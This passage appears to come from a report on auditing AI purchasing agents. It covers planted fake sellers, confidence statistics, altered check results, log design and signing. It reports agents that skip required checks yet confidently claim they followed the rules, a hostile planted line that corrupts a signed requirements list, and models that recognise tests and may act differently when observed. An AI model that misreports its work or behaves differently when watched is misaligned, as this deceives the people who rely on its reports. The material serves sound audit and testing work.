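A bank could run the same test on cash deposits just below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The test would miss a customer who always deposits $6,000, just as it would miss sixty invoices for $150 each at the firm. Clustering tests therefore work best alongside totals for each counterparty.

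### Planted sellers

The auditor has to know which sellers are cheats to measure how many of them the agent catches and how many honest sellers it turns away. This requires planting sellers of both kinds and simulating the payments.

An auditor could adopt two practices from ScamWorld, which tests agents on rebuilt websites. Wu and colleagues kept only one site from each template or campaign, because fifty copies of one fake shop test much the same skill. They also judged the outcome from the website's record of clicks and payments, not from what the agent wrote. This was a good choice because agents that expressed doubts in their reasoning often left them out of their responses.

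Some of ScamWorld's fake trust signals appeared only on scam sites, so a model could learn to treat the signal itself as proof of fraud. To avoid this weakness, an auditor's test should include honest sellers that look suspicious, such as a genuine shop that opened last month and has no reviews.

An auditor can use planted sellers to measure the agent's error rates on the frauds the auditor thought of, but not to learn how common fraud is in the firm's real market or how the agent would handle a new kind of fraud.

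### Why thirty clean deals prove little

Suppose an auditor examines 30 large transactions and the agent ran the required checks in all of them. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent transactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an auditor finds no failures in a random sample of 30 transactions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this limit, giving 10% here. With one failure in the 30, the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

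A record without fraud losses is even weaker evidence. If 1% of sellers cheat, there is a 74% chance that a group of 30 sellers includes no cheats, so an agent that never checked would probably have a clean record too. The auditor would need about 3,000 large deals to observe 30 real cheats.

The problem gets worse as the stakes rise, because the agent must miss a smaller share of cheats while the firm makes fewer such deals. Under the logarithmic rule with k = 0.1, the right amount of vetting leaves an expected fraud loss of $10 per deal, whatever the stake. The table shows how many planted cheats the agent would have to catch in a row to show with 95% confidence that its expected loss is at most $10, when 1% of sellers cheat.

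| Stake | Highest acceptable share of cheats missed | Planted cheats needed, with none missed |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 8.3% | 35 |
| $120,000 | 0.83% | 358 |
| $1,200,000 | 0.083% | 3,594 |

Few firms place thousands of million-dollar orders, and none would want to learn from real frauds of that size. Testing the agent with planted fake sellers is the only practical way to gather the evidence, though it would be hard to make 3,594 that are convincing and different from one another. For the largest deals, a firm will probably also have to rely on escrow or human approval.

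An auditor also needs enough honest sellers to measure the false-alarm rate. If the agent turns away none of 53 honest sellers, the number of legitimate sites in ScamWorld, its false-alarm rate could still be 5.5%. For the laptop order, a check that catches 90% of cheats starts to lose money when the false-alarm rate passes 9.1%, so 5.5% is low enough.

### A changed check result

An agent can run every required check and ignore the results. To test for this, the auditor replays a deal and changes only what the check returns, from clean to flagged, from flagged to clean, or to no result.

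Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with 43 cases and three agents. When they made one decisive record unavailable, the agents still acted in 47% to 53% of the cases. Of the 66 runs in which an agent acted anyway, 65 included a call to the affected tool, so the agents had usually looked for the record. In a subset of 22 cases, the researchers instead changed a record so that it ruled out the action, and the share of runs in which agents acted fell by 55 to 70 percentage points. These agents responded much more strongly to an unfavorable record than to a missing one. A purchasing agent with the same habit might refuse a seller with a bad credit report but pay one with no report.

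Oddly, the agents were more careful when the requester said that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Two agents went from acting in 23 of the 43 cases to acting in 6, and the third went from 20 to 10. Adding irrelevant records led the agents to make about one more lookup per case, with no clear change in how often they acted, which is another reason not to judge an agent by its effort alone.

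*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports similar failures in agents that had to follow a company handbook. Agents often ran a required check and then acted against its result. Others skipped the check. Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the rules.

An agent can complete a task successfully even if it skipped a required check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined customer-service tasks that agents had completed successfully. In these tasks, a standard agent skipped a lookup that the policy required before 25% of its airline changes and 48% of its retail changes.

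Before running this test, the auditor has to work out whether the check's result should affect the agent's decision. A flag from the check with a 10% false-alarm rate, for example, shouldn't stop the laptop order by itself. The test also doesn't show whether the check is reliable. An agent that always follows credit reports would pass the test and still be fooled by a forged report. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents often adopted false information from their tools, sometimes after questioning it in their reasoning.

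### What the log must hold

All of this depends on a log with enough detail to reconstruct each decision:

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Amount and payment method | To find the stake and how much the firm could recover |
| Linked transactions | To calculate the exposure |
| Evidence seen, with its source and time | To separate what the agent knew from what emerged later |
| Cost of each check | To plot effort and find waste |
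| Result of each check | To compare it with the agent's summary and decision |
| Decision, including refusals | To find honest sellers whom the agent turned away |
| Authority | To see which mandate, policy version or approval applied |

Ordinary software should write these entries as events happen, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Each piece of evidence also has to be about the right party. If an agent reads an amount from one charge, Lin and colleagues' scoring program doesn't accept it as evidence about another charge, even if the two amounts match. Similarly, a credit report on a company with a similar name shouldn't count as a check on the laptop seller.

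### What a signature proves

Signing the log makes later changes easy to detect, but a signed log can still record an inadequate check. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) separates six questions about an agent's transaction: whether the agent had permission, what it did, whether that met its obligation, who caused any failure, what the loss was, and who should now pay what. A mandate helps answer the question of permission, but it doesn't show whether the agent looked into the seller.

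*Get In, Decide, Prove* explains what each kind of record can show. The agent's own record shows only what the agent reports having seen. A seller's signature shows that the seller committed to certain terms, and an independent witness can confirm that a website displayed them. A payment processor's receipt covers the amount, recipient, time and payment status. The paper's pilot found no seller-signed offer at four large merchants before the point of commitment, so the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms at that stage.

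*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much signing helps in a system where one model lists the user's requirements, software signs the list, and other models act on it. Software then compares the final decision with the list. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of attacked runs that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%.

Then they planted one hostile line where the first model would read it before the signing. The share of bad decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% for another small model, gemma-4-12b. In each of these cases, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. Extra checks before signing blocked all the bad decisions, but also refused 46% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B and 22% with gemma-4-12b.

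The tasks were artificial, but a purchasing agent could fail in the same way. If it misreads a credit report and records "seller passed", the signed entry proves only that the agent recorded a pass. To judge the agent's checks, the auditor has to repeat the assessment from the original reports for a sample of deals.

### Who audits, and what may they see?

The firm has the records and bears many of the losses, but it may have too few large deals to learn much. The company that supplies the agent can pool records from many customers, but it has an interest in a good result. An outside auditor has less reason to overrate the agent but needs access to it. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for Evolutionairy AI, want a neutral body that earns no fees in the same market to decide whether an agent met its obligation. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends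 standard rules on access for independent evaluators of advanced AI systems.

Giving an auditor access to a purchase log raises privacy problems, because the log can contain bank details, negotiated prices and staff names. *Get In, Decide, Prove* keeps personal data and payment credentials out of its records. But an auditor calculating exposure still needs to know which payments went to the same account. The firm can replace each account number with a code that its software computes using a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so the auditor can match payments without being able to recover the account number. The auditor needs full records only for the deals they reassess by hand.

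A convincing fake shop planted on the open web might also harm outsiders by attracting their agents, so the auditor should make it available only to the agent under test.

### Does the agent behave differently in a test?

An agent that recognises a planted seller as a test might check more carefully than usual. It might also take more risks because it believes no real money is at stake.

Many models can recognise tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. The models' scores for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest commercial model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. However, a model that can recognise tests when asked might not do so while shopping.

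The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that almost all models' answers were much less biased by their own values when a note announced an evaluation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In ScamWorld, assuring agents that their payments were real barely changed how often scams succeeded.

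An agent may suspect a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models in its survey almost never mentioned a test, and that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. A test in which a ten-person firm suddenly orders 300 cables would therefore be too implausible. Auditors can copy the firm's past orders and change only the seller.

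Auditors can also announce the test in half of the runs. If the agent checks more in those runs, its behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being watched, and the unannounced runs are the better guide to ordinary purchases. If it checks the same amount in both, either being watched doesn't affect its checking or it had already inferred that the unannounced runs were tests.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A purchasing agent's auditor can also examine the firm's real deals, which are not staged. If the agent runs the required check in 95% of planted $12,000 orders but only 60% of comparable real ones, the auditor should trust the 60% figure.
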